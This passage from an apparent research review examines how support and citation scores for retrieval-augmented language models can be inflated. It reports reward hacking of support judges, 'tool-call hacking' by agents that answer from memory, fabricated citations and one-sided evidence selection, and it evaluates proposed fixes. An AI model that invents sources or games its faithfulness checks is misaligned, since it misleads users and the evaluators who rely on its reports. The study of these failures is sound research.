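Suppose the model wrote four sentences about the lighthouse: "The granite tower is 31 metres tall", "The lighthouse has closed", "It now houses a small museum" and "It closed 97 years after builders finished it". The first is copied, the second is vacuous and the third has no support, so all three get zero credit. Only the last needs evidence, has it, and is in the model's own words. If its credit is 1 and the group contains only these sentences, its advantage is about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6. A sentence that fails a test never has a higher advantage than one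 that earns credit, however good the rest of its answer is.

#### Results

They trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five datasets, three of which they had not used in training. In the median case, the share of authored sentences without support fell by 38%, and the number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by 46%. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the trained model copied less, refused less and wrote a smaller share of vacuous sentences than the original. For Qwen3.5-9B, exact match on ASQA hardly changed, at 44.9%.

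Averaged over the 20 combinations, the support score was 90.6% with this method and 92.7% with GRPO and the KL penalty. A developer choosing by support score would have picked the GRPO model, even though it refused more and wrote less.

Crediting sentences separately was not enough. A version without the copying and vacuity tests copied more than the original model in every combination. Removing only the vacuity test raised Qwen3.5-9B's error rate on ExpertQA from 3.7% to 7.5%.

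These error rates come from Gemma-4-31B, a judge that played no part in training. People also checked one authored sentence from each version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of 250 ELI5 questions. They found no support for 33.2% of the original model's sentences and 24.8% of the trained model's. This is a relative drop of about 25%, compared with the 38% drop the judge measured for the same model and dataset, so the improvement is real but the judge's figure may be too high. In 75 comparisons of whole answers, people preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the original's 12 times, with the rest tied, but this difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

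#### Limits

The copying test only matches strings of words, so a model could copy a passage undetected by changing every fifth word. That doesn't seem to have happened. Pham and colleagues looked for sentences that stayed very close to a passage, and in 17 of the 20 combinations they found fewer than in the original models' answers.

The method also makes models too willing to answer, because a refusal receives no reward. The trained models answered most of the questions that the original models had correctly declined, and on those questions the judge usually preferred the refusal. Pham and colleagues suggest combining their reward with one for justified refusals. They left larger models for future work and ran each competing method only once per model.

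Like other support measures, the method also can't tell whether the model wrote a sentence from memory.

### When the reader needs a quotation

A supported sentence copied from a source is faithful to it and is sometimes the best answer a model can give. A lawyer asking what a contract says usually wants its exact words. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had 31 people check answers that ranged from plain quotations to free writing. Sentences took over 40% longer to verify when quotations were paraphrased, and up to three times as long in some of the freer styles. They recommend staying closer to the source when mistakes have serious consequences and readers need to check often.

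People also found answers more useful as the wording moved further from direct quotation. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The answer made up of quotations gave the facts about each director but did not include the conclusion, "no", because no source compared them. Another question was how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar. The model responded with nine quotations, many about how to do the test.

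Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, go further and train models to copy more, because the models that copied more in the RAGTruth dataset also made fewer unsupported statements. Pham and colleagues, who took their human labels from the same dataset, treat this pattern as a flaw in the score.

Their best evidence comes from passages that contradict what a model has learned, similar to the tests that replace a fact to see whether the model follows the passage. On one such benchmark, FaithEval, their version of Llama-3-8B gave the answer stated in the passage 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method. This suggests that training a model to copy can make it rely more on what it reads, which a support score can't measure. But 241 of their 365 training examples came from FaithEval, though they removed these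 from the test. On ConFiQA, a similar benchmark, the lead over the best method that hadn't trained on it was 5 to 9 points. The training examples also paired the best copied answer with the correct conclusion and other copied answers with wrong ones, so copying may not explain all of the improvement.

Pham and colleagues' results cast doubt on their claim that an ordinary support reward already produces word-for-word quotation for the applications that need it. Plain GRPO did teach Qwen to copy, but its 14-word answers contained far fewer of the facts people had asked for, and the copied text wasn't marked as quotation. In the answers that Worledge and colleagues tested, quotation marks showed readers which words came from the source, so they only had to find the passage and check that the model hadn't taken it out of context.

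Evaluators can allow for useful quotation by reporting the support score, the share of copied sentences, and the support rate for sentences the system wrote itself. If copied sentences are supported at the human-labelled rate, a score of 96% could come from a system that copies 80% of its sentences and supports 88% of its own, or from one that copies 20% and supports 95% of its own. The first system might be better for finding clauses in a contract, while the second would be safer for combining sources, where there is often no sentence to copy.

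## How can the choice of evidence raise the score?

Changing the evidence can also raise a support score, even if the answer stays the same. A support check takes the cited text as given, so the choice of that text partly determines the result. The model doesn't always make that choice, because a search program decides which documents the model sees, and other software may shorten them first.

### Checking against a summary

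Long passages take a lot of compute to process, so some systems summarise them before the model reads them. Suppose a summariser condenses the lighthouse passages accurately but adds that the board closed the lighthouse "to save money". If the model repeats this and cites the summary, claim 4 gets full support. The answer's score rises from 0.60 to 0.80, although the original passages contain nothing about money.

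Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, called this "attribution laundering" and measured it on 944 ASQA questions. A summariser cut the retrieved passages to about 8% of their length, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote answers that cited the summaries. Citation precision, measured with an entailment classifier, was 0.86 when the answers were compared with the summaries but 0.12 when they were compared with the original text. The share of unsupported claims was 17% against the summaries and 88% against the originals.

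The summariser kept no record of which sentences it had used, so Mody had to recover them:

1. A program ranks the source sentences by how closely their wording matches a piece of the summary, and keeps the top ten.
2. The classifier tests each of the ten alone. A sentence counts as a source if the classifier gives at least a 0.5 probability that it entails the piece of summary.
3. The recovered sentences replace the summary as the cited evidence. If there are none, the citation gets no credit.

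On average, this procedure found a source for only 41% of the summary pieces. Some of the rest may have had good sources that it missed. A summary worded differently from its source might not match the right sentence closely enough to reach the top ten. A summary that combines facts from two sentences fails because neither sentence supports it alone. The same classifier picks the evidence and scores it, so its errors can compound. Nobody compared its results with human judgments.

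Mody's results for other methods suggest that measurement error accounts for a substantial part of the gap. When the model read the full passages, precision was only 0.51, so 0.12 looks less extreme than it would next to a perfect score. LLMLingua-2, which shortens text only by deleting words, showed a similar drop, from 0.53 to 0.10. Deleting words can change a sentence's meaning, but probably not often enough to explain this drop. More likely, the recovery procedure often failed on the fragmented text.

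The gap remained after some changes to the method. With recovery thresholds between 0.3 and 0.8, precision against the sources ranged from 0.15 to 0.08. A second classifier, tested on 100 of the questions, gave a precision of 0.78 against the summaries and 0.13 against the sources. But both tests kept the search for ten similar sentences and the rule that a single sentence must be enough to support a claim. The experiment shows that checking against summaries can give a much higher score, but it doesn't establish how many of the claims actually lacked support in the sources.

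Even an accurate summary leaves the reader with little to check. In one of Mody's examples, the model states that Virginia has 34 state parks and cites a summary that gives the same number. In another, it states that the retrieved documents don't mention who killed some people and cites a summary that makes the same claim. A reader would need the documents themselves to check that claim.

One fix is to select whole sentences and keep their source numbers. With this change, precision was 0.49 whether the classifier used the shortened text or the original, but the model's answers contained 26% of the expected short answers, compared with 34% when it had the full passages.

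*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a system that keeps the link to the source even when a model rewrites the text. A model extracts claims from each document, with a word-for-word quote for each claim, and a program locates the quotes. Every sentence in the final summary must end with identifiers that lead back to these quotes. This guarantees that readers have a specific place to check, but not that the text there supports the sentence. Human annotators found full support for 89% of this system's claims, compared with 68% for a model that summarised the documents directly and cited whole passages.

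### Good support from the wrong sources

An agent can describe its sources accurately and still have chosen the wrong ones. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) measured how accurately a research agent described its sources separately from how well it chose them. The agent ran Qwen3-4B on a laptop.

Chaganti built 63 tasks from recent papers on machine learning and language technology. The agent received a paper's title and abstract as its research question and wrote a brief with citations. Chaganti treated the paper's own reference list, which averaged 17.7 entries, as the correct sources, and all of them were in the collection the agent searched. In some runs the agent used its search results, while in others Chaganti gave it the listed papers. The agent saw between 400 and 1,500 characters of each source.

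In the table, support is the share of cited claims that their source supports, and source recall is the share of listed papers that the agent cited. Chaganti calls the product of these two shares "trustworthy coverage".

| Sources | Characters shown | Support | Source recall | Trustworthy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 400 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Retrieved | 1,500 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
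| Listed papers | 400 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Listed papers | 1,500 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Showing more of each source raised support in both cases. Much of this is probably a real improvement, because a model given only a title and part of an abstract has to guess the rest. But if the judge received the same excerpts as the model, part of the rise could be automatic, since longer excerpts contain more text that could match any claim.

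Support was a poor guide to whether the agent had the right sources. At 400 characters, support was higher with retrieved papers than with the listed ones, although about a third of the retrieved papers that the agent cited weren't on the list. At 1,500 characters, support was equal, but trustworthy coverage was still higher with the listed papers (0.33 against 0.22). The search had found only 43% of the listed papers, and the agent cited over 90% of those, so showing more text could do little to raise recall.

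Support alone doesn't measure how many sources are lost when a brief is repaired after writing, but multiplying it by source recall accounts for that loss. In a separate test with shorter briefs, removing unsupported claims raised support from 0.44 to 0.69 but lowered source recall from 0.39 to 0.27, so trustworthy coverage rose only from 0.17 to 0.18. Finding new citations for weak claims had much the same effect.

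Trustworthy coverage also has weaknesses. It requires a list of correct sources, and a paper's reference list reflects its authors' habits, so an unlisted paper may be just as good. It also leaves out sentences without citations, which made up over half of the text in these briefs. Because the score is the product of support and recall, it doesn't show which of the two is poor, so Chaganti also reports them separately.

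The scores come from an entailment classifier, and Chaganti scored the same 9,226 claims with a second one. The two classifiers agreed on 74.9% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.50, even though they passed almost the same share (51% and 52%). With the second classifier, support still rose as the agent received more text, from 0.44 to 0.61 for retrieved papers and from 0.42 to 0.65 for listed ones. The finding of equal scores at 1,500 characters was less robust. Neither classifier had been compared with human labels on these documents, and the study covers one small model.

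### Citing many passages at once

Citation precision is meant to stop a model from raising its support score with extra citations, but the penalty may be too small.

Guan tested this with 450 facts that human annotators had traced to two or more news articles. In one control, a program added the second-best-matching article to every citation, whether or not it supported the claim. The table compares this control with Guan's system and Attribute First, an earlier system that selects source text before writing.

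| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute First | 61% | 38% | 47% |
| Extra article added every time | 55% | 57% | 56% |
| Guan's system | 75% | 64% | 69% |

Guan included the control to show that the new system's high recall didn't come from excess citation, and the results do show that. They also show that excess citation can still raise a score that combines precision with recall. Adding articles blindly gave a higher F1 than Attribute First, with precision only 6 points lower.

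The test favoured extra citations because every fact had at least two sources, so the added article was often right. Precision should fall more for facts with one source. Guan also compared citations with the annotators' sources instead of asking a judge about support. Guan therefore measured the effect on source recall, but the effect on a support score is inferred from the formula.

The score can also depend on whether a precision rule judges snippets separately or together. In the reward that Shao and colleagues used for *DR Tulu*, the judge assesses all the snippets cited for a claim together, so one irrelevant snippet among several good ones might not lower the score. This is a possible weakness in the rule, not evidence that their agent learned to exploit it.

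Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, use a stricter rule that counts only the first *k* citations, so adding more after that can't raise the score. But when they tested 18 models on questions that required several documents, the models tended to cite too little. Excess citation is probably less of a concern for ordinary models than for models trained with a reward for recall.

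### Leaving out the evidence that disagrees

Suppose ten documents discuss why the lighthouse closed. Three give cost as the reason, and seven give the radio beacon. An agent that reads and cites only two of the three documents about cost could get a perfect support score for saying that the board wanted to save money, because the judge never sees the other eight documents.

In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of selection by scoring each document from −1 to 1, according to which side of a claim it supports and how strongly. They compare the average score of the documents an agent opened with the average for the whole pool. If every lighthouse document scored 1 or −1, the agent's average would be 1 and the pool's would be −0.4.

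The experiment tested two models on 200 questions from medical systematic reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies. Each model searched for four rounds. The average stance of the studies it opened differed by 0.24 between searches that listed supporting studies first and searches that listed opposing ones first, although the pool was the same. This is direct evidence that the order of search results affects which side an agent reads. The experiment didn't measure support scores, so it doesn't show that a one-sided report could still score well, though the argument for that is strong.

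Their method for estimating the pool's average from a biased search starts with a predicted score for every document. It then uses the opened documents to correct the prediction:

$$\hat\theta = \bar m + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_t-m_t}{N\,p_t\,s_t}$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average prediction for the $N$ documents in the pool. The search can last up to $K$ rounds and stops after $T$. In round $t$, the agent opens a document with actual score $Y_t$ and predicted score $m_t$. The agent had probability $p_t$ of choosing that document and probability $s_t$ of searching for that long. Dividing by these probabilities gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to reach. A final step moves the estimate towards $\bar m$, because a few unlikely documents can otherwise distort it.

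On the medical questions, this reduced the effect of document order by 39% and the average error by 9%, compared with simply averaging the opened studies. Without the final step, the method did slightly worse than the simple average on both measures. The method needs a known pool and a log of the agent's choice probabilities, which an outside auditor of a commercial product usually won't have. It also gives weak and strong studies the same weight unless someone sets the weights in advance, so its target isn't the truth.

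*DeepTRACE* (2025) reports that commercial agents gave one-sided answers to between 54.7% and 94.8% of debate questions, depending on the agent. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to opposite framings of the same debate, which suggests that it looked for evidence to fit the question. But a reader can't tell from a one-sided answer whether the agent ignored opposing evidence or never found it.

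In Guan's experiments on conflicting news reports, the model received all the articles. Across 245 stories, direct summaries reported only 18% of the conflicts between articles, compared with 22% for Attribute First and 61% for Guan's system. The direct summaries usually gave a single value as if the articles agreed. If one article reports 30 deaths and another reports 47, a summary that gives only the first number and cites the first article is still fully supported.

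The omitted evidence can also be better than the cited evidence. *DRNOISE* (2026) adds one plausible document that directly states a wrong answer, while the right answer has to be worked out from records. Some agents found the records but still gave the planted answer, and a citation to the planted document would pass a support check.

#### Scoring contradictions separately

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETRACER*, respond to this problem by looking for contradictions as well as support. Their system, eTracer, splits an answer into claims and compares each one with sentences from all the supplied text, not just the cited passages. It labels each sentence as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and sorts the claims accordingly:

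| | No sentence contradicts it | At least one sentence contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one sentence supports it** | Faithful | Ambiguous |
| **No sentence supports it** | Unverified | Hallucinated |

If a fourth passage dated the lighthouse to 1873, claim 1 would change from faithful to ambiguous, even though Passage A still supported it. An ordinary support score would stay the same.

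On answers to biomedical questions and summaries of medical texts, eTracer had an F1 of 0.94 for finding contradicting sentences and 0.71 for supporting ones. The 0.94 probably overstates how well it would handle real disagreements, because Chu and colleagues balanced the data by adding a contradicting sentence for each claim, and some were simple negations, such as "Clear nasal passages are not good for sleep". A conflict between the results of two clinical trials is rarely so easy to recognise.

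eTracer also can't find a contradiction in a document that the search never returned. It would help with Guan's news stories, where the model had both death tolls, but not with the lighthouse agent that read only two documents. The two problems need separate checks.

### Inventing the reference

A model can also cite a source that doesn't exist. The citation fails any support check that involves opening the source, but it can still get credit from a reader or reward function that only checks whether citations are present. The identifier check in Shao and colleagues' reward is one safeguard.

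Zain Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* examines one possible cause of fake citations. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse at the goal itself. If raters prefer answers with sources but rarely look them up, training on their preferences might teach a model to invent sources.

Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis in advance, then put 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine to three open-weight models that had no search tool. The study tested each model at four stages of training, from the base model to the final release, for a total of twelve checkpoints. A third of the questions asked for well-known works, a third for real but rarely cited ones, and a third for works that don't exist. A program looked up the citations in databases, and a language model with web access reviewed those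 the program couldn't confirm.

Changing only the prompt gave the clearest result. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation, first for the original twelve checkpoints and then after Naboulsi added three more.

| Checkpoints | Neutral prompt | Prompt asks for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, original set | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Later stages, original set | 34.2% | 73.7% |
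| Base models, larger set | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Later stages, larger set | 35.2% | 74.9% |

Asking for citations changed the rate by 47.8 points more in the later stages than in the base models (41.5 points in the larger set). Answer length doesn't explain this, because in the later stages of the original set, asking for citations produced a rate 28 points higher than asking for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Part of the effect comes from the models citing more, since an answer counts if it contains even one invented reference.

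The three original base models had low rates of invention because they rarely gave citations, doing so in only 5% to 21% of their answers across all prompts. A fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, cited more often, and its rate of invention rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations.

#### Is it reward hacking?

Some of the results fit that explanation. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, with no information about which ones were real. It scored the final model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the rate fell to 52%, so the preference was almost entirely due to the number of citations. A reward like this would favour models that invent more references.

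But Naboulsi's main prediction failed. He expected training to increase invention most for obscure works, where a model is unlikely to remember the right reference but can still answer honestly. The estimated rate for these works did rise, from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the final stage, but invention rose about as steeply for well-known works. The original set had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. The larger set had an 83% chance, and its estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

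Most of the increase had also appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. That stage comes before preference training and offers no reward to exploit directly. This timing fits better with the rival explanation Naboulsi describes, that the models have learned to follow instructions and still do so when asked for sources they can't look up.

Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", which seems fair, and perhaps slightly generous to the reward-hacking account. The differences between prompts are more reliable than the rates themselves. On a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the checking process caught 78% of the invented ones, and 78% of those it flagged were invented. The judge's verdicts also shifted towards "fabricated" partway through the study, although Naboulsi found no clear sign that this affected some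 prompts more than others.

A direct test would change the reward during training and count the invented references. *Better Call Reward* (2026) comes close, training a legal reasoning model with a reward for citations. The reward clearly produced more citations, raising the number of citation patterns per answer from 0.056 to 0.609, but it is still unclear whether it produced invented ones. In 84 answers, a program found 12 case names, all in a valid format. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times, and "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. But the program kept only one word for each party, so "Shoe v. Washington" is probably the real case *International Shoe v. Washington*.

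## Does training on support make models more faithful?

Rewarding a model for support should raise its support score, just as rewarding it for citations produces more citations, but neither result means that the model has become more faithful.

Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring answers more likely, so a rise in the score mainly confirms that the training worked. The judge's error rates can also change during training. Suppose 80% of a model's claims have support, and the judge passes 90% of the supported claims and rejects 90% of the unsupported ones. The measured score is 74%. If the model then learns a way of writing that gets half of its unsupported claims past the judge, the measured score rises to 82%, although the share of claims with support is still 80%.

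A judge not used in training can detect this, unless it makes the same mistakes as the training judge. But only a causal test, which changes the evidence or the reasoning trace, can show whether the model relies on its evidence more than it did before training.

### Proof-of-Use

Rewarding a model only for correct answers had no detectable effect on post-rationalization in Khan and Bhuyan's tests. Ma and colleagues designed Proof-of-Use to reward an agent both for correct answers and for using its evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with several search tools.

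They call the problem "tool-call hacking". An agent does this when it earns a high reward by calling its tools in the right format and answering correctly, but its reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what the tools return. An agent that received Passage A but gave the date 1871 from memory would earn the same reward as one that took the date from the passage.

The paper lists two signs of tool-call hacking: the agent relies on a narrow set of tools, or its reasoning and answers stay the same when someone changes what the tools return. Most of the evidence concerns the narrow choice of tools. Ma and colleagues retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools and the usual rewards for format and correctness. The retrained agent made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens web pages. This is probably a bad way to do research, but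 an agent that uses one tool can still read the results carefully.

#### The three rewards

After each tool response, a Proof-of-Use agent must state whether the response was helpful and list the identifiers of the evidence it will use. The citation reward for that step is 1 if the format is valid, the identifiers exist, and the list matches the statement (at least one identifier for "yes", none for "no"), and −1 otherwise. The agent's overall citation reward is the average over these steps, or 0 if it answered without calling a tool.

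This reward doesn't depend on what the evidence contains, so an agent could earn the maximum by always answering "yes" and citing the first search result.

The evidence-sensitive reward is meant to prevent that. It uses the probability that the agent gives to "yes", written $q$ for the real tool response and $q'$ for an altered one:

$$R_{\text{evidence}} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the agent answered "yes"} \\ q' - q & \text{if the agent answered "no"} \end{cases}$$

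If the agent answered "yes", the test replaces the cited evidence with text on an unrelated topic, and the agent's confidence should fall. If it answered "no", the test replaces one of the results with a passage that a language model has written to seem relevant to the question, and the agent's confidence should rise. An agent whose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.2 after its evidence is replaced earns 0.7. In the main experiments, the test runs on one randomly chosen step per answer.

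The reward is based on a causal test, but of the agent's verdict about the evidence rather than its answer. An agent could earn the reward by learning to recognise whether a passage is on topic, and still answer from memory. Changing 1871 to 1881 in Passage A would be a better test of whether the agent uses the passage, because the passage would stay on topic. The inserted passage may also be false, and an agent that recognised this and kept answering "no" would earn nothing.

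The third reward scores the final answer. It combines answer support, $R_{\text{support}}$, with correctness, $R_{\text{correct}}$:

$$R_{\text{answer}} = \alpha R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{correct}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(\tau-\bar c)}}$$

$R_{\text{support}}$ is the Ragas faithfulness score of the answer against the evidence the agent cited, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It is 0 if the agent never called a tool or never completed a valid citation step. $\bar c$ is a running average of the agent's recent accuracy, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the weight on support changes around $\tau$. With $\kappa = 10$ and $\tau = 0.5$, for example, the weight would be 0.88 at 30% accuracy and 0.12 at 70%.

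The total reward is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the overall format is invalid. Support therefore never makes up more than a third of the reward, and it matters less as the agent improves. This probably makes the kind of inflation that Pham and colleagues saw when support was the whole reward less likely. It also means the last stage of training does little to keep support high.

#### What each part adds

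Ma and colleagues tested the parts by comparing training curves:

- Without the answer-support reward, training became very unstable and often collapsed in its later stages.
- With a fixed average of support and correctness instead of the schedule, the agent improved more slowly at first and levelled off lower.
- With two evidence tests per answer instead of one, training was more stable and final performance was higher.

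The last result is their main argument for the evidence-sensitive reward. They did not isolate the citation reward in the same way.

These curves track how well the agent does its task, so they suggest that a support reward can help an agent learn to answer correctly. They don't show that its final answers have better support. The main results have the same limit because they also measure accuracy. On seven question sets, Proof-of-Use was 4 to 11 points more accurate than the retrained DeepResearcher, according to a language-model judge. Some of that lead may come from its starting point, because the Proof-of-Use agent first learned to imitate examples written by GPT-5. Imitation alone wasn't enough, since an agent trained only on those examples got 45.5% on HotpotQA, compared with 67.2% after reinforcement learning. But there was no comparison with an agent that first learned from the same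 examples and was then rewarded only for correctness.

No independent judge scored the support for the trained agent's answers. The closest test to a causal one replaced a tool response's text with the single word "content". In the printed example, DeepResearcher carries on as if it had found the information, while the Proof-of-Use agent marks the response as unhelpful and tries another tool. Ma and colleagues report that this contrast was consistent but give no rates. The test also closely resembles the Proof-of-Use agent's training, which rewarded it for noticing that useful text had disappeared. A more informative test, based on their own definition of tool-call hacking, would have made meaningful changes to the evidence and counted how often the trained agent's answer changed.

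### VERITAS

Zhou and colleagues did measure the property they rewarded. They retrained Search-R1 with its usual reward of 1 for an exact answer, plus rewards for two of the links in their VERITAS framework: information to thought, with a weight of 0.05, and thought to answer, with a weight of 0.02. They left out the link from thought to query because existing agents already did well on it.

Asking Claude to judge every step during training would have been too slow and expensive. The researchers instead had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples from Search-R1 and used most of them to train a smaller model, based on Qwen2.5-14B, to give the information-to-thought reward. The thought-to-answer reward came from the word check.

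With both rewards, the information-to-thought score on the three general question sets rose from 73.4% to 85.3%. These are averages over all seven question sets:

| Reward added to correctness | Accuracy | Information to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Information to thought | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| Thought to answer | 43.9% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Both | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

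The thought-to-answer reward seems to have added almost nothing, since rewarding only the link from information to thought raised the thought-to-answer score just as much. With both rewards, that score rose from 64.4% to 86.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA but fell from 89.8% to 83.8% on TriviaQA.

The gain from information to thought is larger and more consistent, but the same model was used to give the reward and measure the result. Zhou and colleagues argue that they avoided circularity by using a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they used that judge to score the existing agents, not the ones they trained. They also compared the reward model's judgments with one author's labels on 100 examples and found 91% agreement, but the examples came from Search-R1 before the new training.

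Their own figures suggest that a change in how an agent writes can shift the reward model's error by several points, and the reported gain is only 12 points. For the original Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the reward model's score was about 3 points higher than Claude's (71.2% against 68.5%). For the version with a format reward, which wrote very different traces, it was about 10 points higher (33.9% against 24.1%).

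The instructions to the judge are also looser than the definition of this link. The judge only has to check whether the reasoning "considers the retrieved information", not whether it draws valid conclusions from it. In one example, Search-R1 looks for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. The results name Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of a banker, yet the model writes that, based on the search results, there is no information about her husband. Zhou and colleagues rightly present this as unfaithful. But the model did consider the results, so a judge that followed its instructions literally could rate the reasoning as faithful.

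#### Was the higher score reward hacking?

For the results above, the agent trained on correctness alone for one epoch (one pass through the training data), and then the other rewards increased gradually over half an epoch. When the information-to-thought reward applied from the start, the score for that link was 76.6% instead of 69.7%, and accuracy was 43.3% instead of 44.7%. Zhou and colleagues describe this higher score with lower accuracy as reward hacking.

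Training on support may make models more faithful, but these figures don't establish it. Accuracy was about the same as for the agent with no added reward, so the early reward could have improved reasoning without reducing accuracy. It could also have taught the agent phrases that the reward model scored highly. A judge that played no part in training could help decide between these explanations and would show how much of the smaller gain was real.

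### Rewarding individual steps

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards the steps of a trace separately. Its reward for the final answer depends on the model's rates of correct answers ($x_0$) and wrong answers ($y_0$) before training. A correct answer earns $y_0$, a wrong answer earns $-x_0$, and declining an answerable question earns 0. Declining an unanswerable question counts as correct. A model therefore gains more from a correct answer if it began with many wrong ones, and loses more from a mistake if it was already accurate.

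A verifier then checks whether each step is supported by the facts needed to answer the question. Let $V$ be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and let $A$ be the advantage of the whole answer. In the best-performing version, training multiplies the learning signal for every word in the step by

$$M = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } A > 0 \\ 1 - V & \text{if } A \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Training reinforces only the supported steps of a good answer and discourages only the unsupported steps of a bad one, so a lucky guess at the end doesn't reinforce the bad reasoning before it. The method resembles Authored-Sentence Credit, but the required facts come from the dataset's annotations, so the model can't improve its score by choosing convenient evidence. It needs annotated data and gives no credit for a valid line of reasoning that the annotators didn't list.

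The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on MuSiQue. It didn't rise meaningfully under plain GRPO or TruthRL, another method that penalises wrong answers more than refusals. The comparison with TruthRL suggests that credit for individual steps caused the rise, since changing the reward for final answers wasn't enough.

The effect on answers is less clear. These are averages over three question sets for the same model:

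| Training | Correct | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| GRPO with the new answer reward | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with step credit | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| Both | 82.4% | 7.3% |

The answer reward accounts for most of the drop in wrong answers. Step credit alone reduced correct answers by 5 points, but adding the answer reward brought them almost back to the original level.

Two mathematics benchmarks that the model hadn't trained on provide some outside evidence for the gain in faithful steps. A language model compared each step with a reference solution, and the share of faithful steps was about 6.5 points higher than after plain GRPO. This is a useful check because the tasks and the standard for faithfulness both differ from those used in training. But the comparison measures whether the steps are sound, not whether the answer depended on them, and the gain is about a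 fifth of the one on MuSiQue.

In another check, which tested an assumption in their theory, Gui and colleagues found fewer fully faithful traces after training. They had Llama-3.3-70B look for traces on MuSiQue in which every step was faithful to the supplied context. Out of 39,876 questions, it found 14,355 such traces before training and 10,208 afterwards. The number of traces that used all the required evidence rose from 10,288 to 15,392. The number of fully faithful traces may have fallen because the trained model attempted more steps, and a single unfaithful step is enough to fail a trace. Still, the fall is hard to reconcile with a large general improvement in faithfulness. Gui and colleagues ran no causal test of whether the answers had come to depend more on the supported steps.

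### Rewarding dependence on the trace

Another approach is to put the causal test itself into the reward. Mendi and Bent (2026) tried this in *Why2Speak* with an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak. The model, Qwen3-8B, writes a reasoning trace before each decision. Speaking was the right choice about 13% of the time.

A wrong decision earned nothing. A correct one earned

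$$r = 1 + 0.3\,d$$

where $d$ is 1 if cutting the trace short would have changed the decision, and 0 if it wouldn't. The model therefore earned a bonus when its correct decision depended on finishing its reasoning.

Cutting a trace short removes some of the reasoning, but it also disrupts the format in which the model is used to deciding. Without any trace, the untrained model spoke at almost 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and disrupting the trace pushed it back towards speaking. A model could therefore receive the bonus for staying silent simply because it needed an intact trace to do so, even if the trace's content made no difference.

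Mendi and Bent separated these effects by replacing the trace with neutral filler of the same length. In the untrained model, keeping only the first half of the trace changed 27.7% of decisions, while filler changed 40.3%. The real reasoning therefore preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the original decisions than filler did. This gap is a better measure of how much decisions depend on the trace's content, and the reward should have increased it.

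They trained three models with each reward and measured the gap again:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| Correctness and dependence | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

None of the trained models had a gap larger than the 12.6 points measured before training. The runs with the bonus varied less than those without it, but the two groups overlap. Someone who trained only one model per reward could have reported a gain of 18 points or a loss of 5, depending on the runs. This variation is also a reason for caution about the other results. For example, Zhou and colleagues repeated one version of their training three times but reported only its accuracy across the repeats.

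The lack of a gain doesn't prove that such rewards can't work. Three runs could miss a modest benefit, and the task used synthetic conversations rather than documents and citations. GRPO also learns nothing when all the answers in a group get the same reward, which happened in about 15 of every 16 groups in the original setup. A longer and more varied run greatly reduced this problem without improving decision quality, but that result doesn't show how the run affected dependence. Mendi and Bent suggest a reward that controls for the format of the trace. The evidence-sensitive reward in Proof-of-Use has a similar weakness, since swapping in unrelated text tests whether relevant material is present more than what it contains.

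### Changing the update instead of the reward

In May 2026, Jia, Benton and Easley, in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, took a different route. They left the reward alone and changed how the model learns from it. Their aim was for information in the prompt to reach the answer through the trace, and not by a shortcut around it. They tried four changes to the update step in GRPO:

- *Update mask* prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the program computes the update.
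- *Gradient mask* leaves that connection open but stops training from strengthening it.
- *CoT Gradient* lets only the words of the trace contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters.
- *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, which makes shortcuts from it less reliable.

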